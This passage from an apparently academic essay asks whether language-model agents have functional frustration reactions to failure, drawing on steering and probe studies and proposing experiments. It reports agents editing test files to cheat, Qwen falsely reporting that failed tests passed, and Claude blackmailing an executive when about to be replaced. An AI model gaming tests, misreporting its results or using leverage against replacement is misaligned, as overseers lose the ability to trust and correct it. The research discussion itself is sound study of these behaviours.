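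Goals seem to last in a similar way. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B keeps encoding the current step of a programming task while it writes the code for that step. The model can't simply carry information forward from token to token, because each transfer by attention uses up one of its layers. They propose that it instead keeps rereading the task, compares it with the code written so far and works out what remains.

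Whether recall of this kind could serve as lasting frustration depends on the theory. Primary frustration in rats can fade within 20 seconds, so Amsel's theory doesn't require a state that lasts through a whole task. In Klinger's theory, a current concern stays latent until a cue brings it back, and recall through attention could reproduce that quite well. Mood is harder to reproduce because a run of failures has to affect how the agent responds to later, unrelated events.

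The evidence for such a spillover in models is mixed. In Jhaveri and colleagues' experiment, Gemma's judged frustration fell almost to zero on a neutral turn after the rejections, but its own ratings of negative emotion stayed higher. Rejection did not make Gemma worse at correcting arithmetic errors.

A state recovered from the context also depends on the record, so deleting every trace of the failed attempts would remove the frustration. A rat, by contrast, can remain affected by an empty box it can no longer see. An experimenter could test how much the record's wording matters by replacing the record with a neutral summary that contains the same facts about the task. If cheating returned to normal, the reaction would depend on how the text described the failures and not just on what the agent knew about them.

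### A reaction or a portrayal?

These results may show that the models have a functional reaction to failure, in which their own failed attempts change an internal state and that state changes what they do next. Alternatively, the models may be imitating people by representing how a frustrated or desperate person would write.

The origin of the vectors favours the second reading. They come from stories about other people, apply to any character, and are largely similar before and after Claude's training as an assistant. Their effects can also look like fiction. In another experiment, Claude played a company's AI system that was about to be replaced and had discovered that an executive was having an affair. Mild steering toward anger made it blackmail him more often, but strong steering made it tell the whole company instead, so it lost its leverage. *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious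 experience*, a set of lecture slides, likewise attributes apparently evaluative representations in language models more to persona modelling than to training with reward, though it notes that these representations affect task choice and error detection.

Cases where a model's internal state doesn't match its writing give some support to the first reading. When steering toward "desperate" made Claude cheat, the transcripts showed no clear signs of emotion. In Gemma, the frustration and desperation probes predicted misbehaviour, but the frustration rating of the text did not. This evidence isn't decisive, because writers also portray people who hide their feelings, and Sofroniew and colleagues found a separate representation of characters who stay outwardly calm when one would expect anger. Jhaveri and colleagues also found that steering along the desperation probe did not increase misbehaviour,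 although they used only weak steering.

When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted the task-badness direction at twice the strength used in the table, Qwen stopped cheating altogether, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that failed tests had passed. This is stronger evidence that the direction, which sets a tone, also seems to be involved in registering failure. They also split the direction into a part that overlaps with emotion vectors and a part that doesn't. Subtracting the emotional part cut cheating from 97% to 33%, and subtracting the other part cut it to 70%. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* found a similar mixture after training with neutral symbols. Its punishment direction promoted words about failure and impossibility and also aligned with negative emotions.

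The two readings can both be true. Sofroniew and colleagues argue that a model performs tasks by playing the character of an assistant, so representations it learned for characters help determine what it does. They add that this doesn't imply the model feels anything. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions* treats the "desperate" pattern in the coding session as useful guidance, because it became active as the model decided to use fewer tokens. But the coincidence in one transcript doesn't show that the pattern caused the decision.

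If portraying frustration leads an agent to edit a test file, the portrayal has much the same effect as a real reaction would. An experimenter could test whether the state depends on the agent's own goal by giving two groups of agents the same record of failed tests, labelled as their own work in one group and as another agent's in the other, and then a new task on which they could cheat. If cheating increased equally in both groups, the reaction would not depend on whose goal had been blocked.

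### Commitment, release, blame and control

There is some evidence of commitment over short stretches of code. Sen Sharma and colleagues could decode the next step of a task from Qwen's activity several tokens before the model began to write it. When they copied this activity into the model as it worked on a program in a different language, it usually carried out the same step there. But when they changed the information the model retrieved again from the task description partway through a step, the model switched to a different step. This looks more like following a written instruction than like Klinger's current concern. Models of this size also did not reliably persist when they met obstacles. It remains unclear whether a chance reminder leads an agent to return to a long task it has paused.

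The evidence on release from a goal mostly concerns success. The encoding of a step fades as the model completes it, and task badness falls once cheating has made the tests pass. Failure doesn't reliably lead to release. The Qwen agents with reduced task badness recognised that the tests contradicted each other, yet those that didn't cheat kept submitting fixes until they reached the limit. In the experiment with Gemma, quitting was an option but accounted for little of the increase in misbehaviour. *AI Wellbeing* reports that models try to end bad interactions when they can, which shows that they withdraw from a situation but not that they have given up a goal.

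Agents write about the causes of their failures. Claude suspected a fault in the test, and Qwen often justified an edit by saying the test contained a typo. Their internal activity may also differ with the cause. Claude's "angry" vector became active when users asked for something harmful, while its "frustrated" vector responded to an uncooperative interface. Jhaveri and colleagues included a hostile partner who kept changing the criteria for success. This raised Gemma's own ratings of negative emotion the most, but the judge saw more frustration after plain rejections of ordinary requests. These comparisons also change the task or the number of rejections, so they can't isolate the effect of blame. That would require blocking the same goal in the same way and changing only the explanation.

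No study appears to have measured whether language-model agents detect control over outcomes. When a user rejects every answer, right or wrong, the model has no control over the verdict. But the comparison conversations contain no rejections, so any effect could come from failure alone. The yoked design from the dog experiments would separate the effect of failure from the effect of lacking control. One agent would receive honest verdicts on its answers, and a second would receive the same sequence of verdicts whatever it wrote. Both would then attempt a new task on which effort improved results. If only the second agent tried less or learned more slowly, lack of control would be the likely cause. In the nearest existing result, rejection did not impair Gemma's arithmetic, which gives no sign of helplessness.
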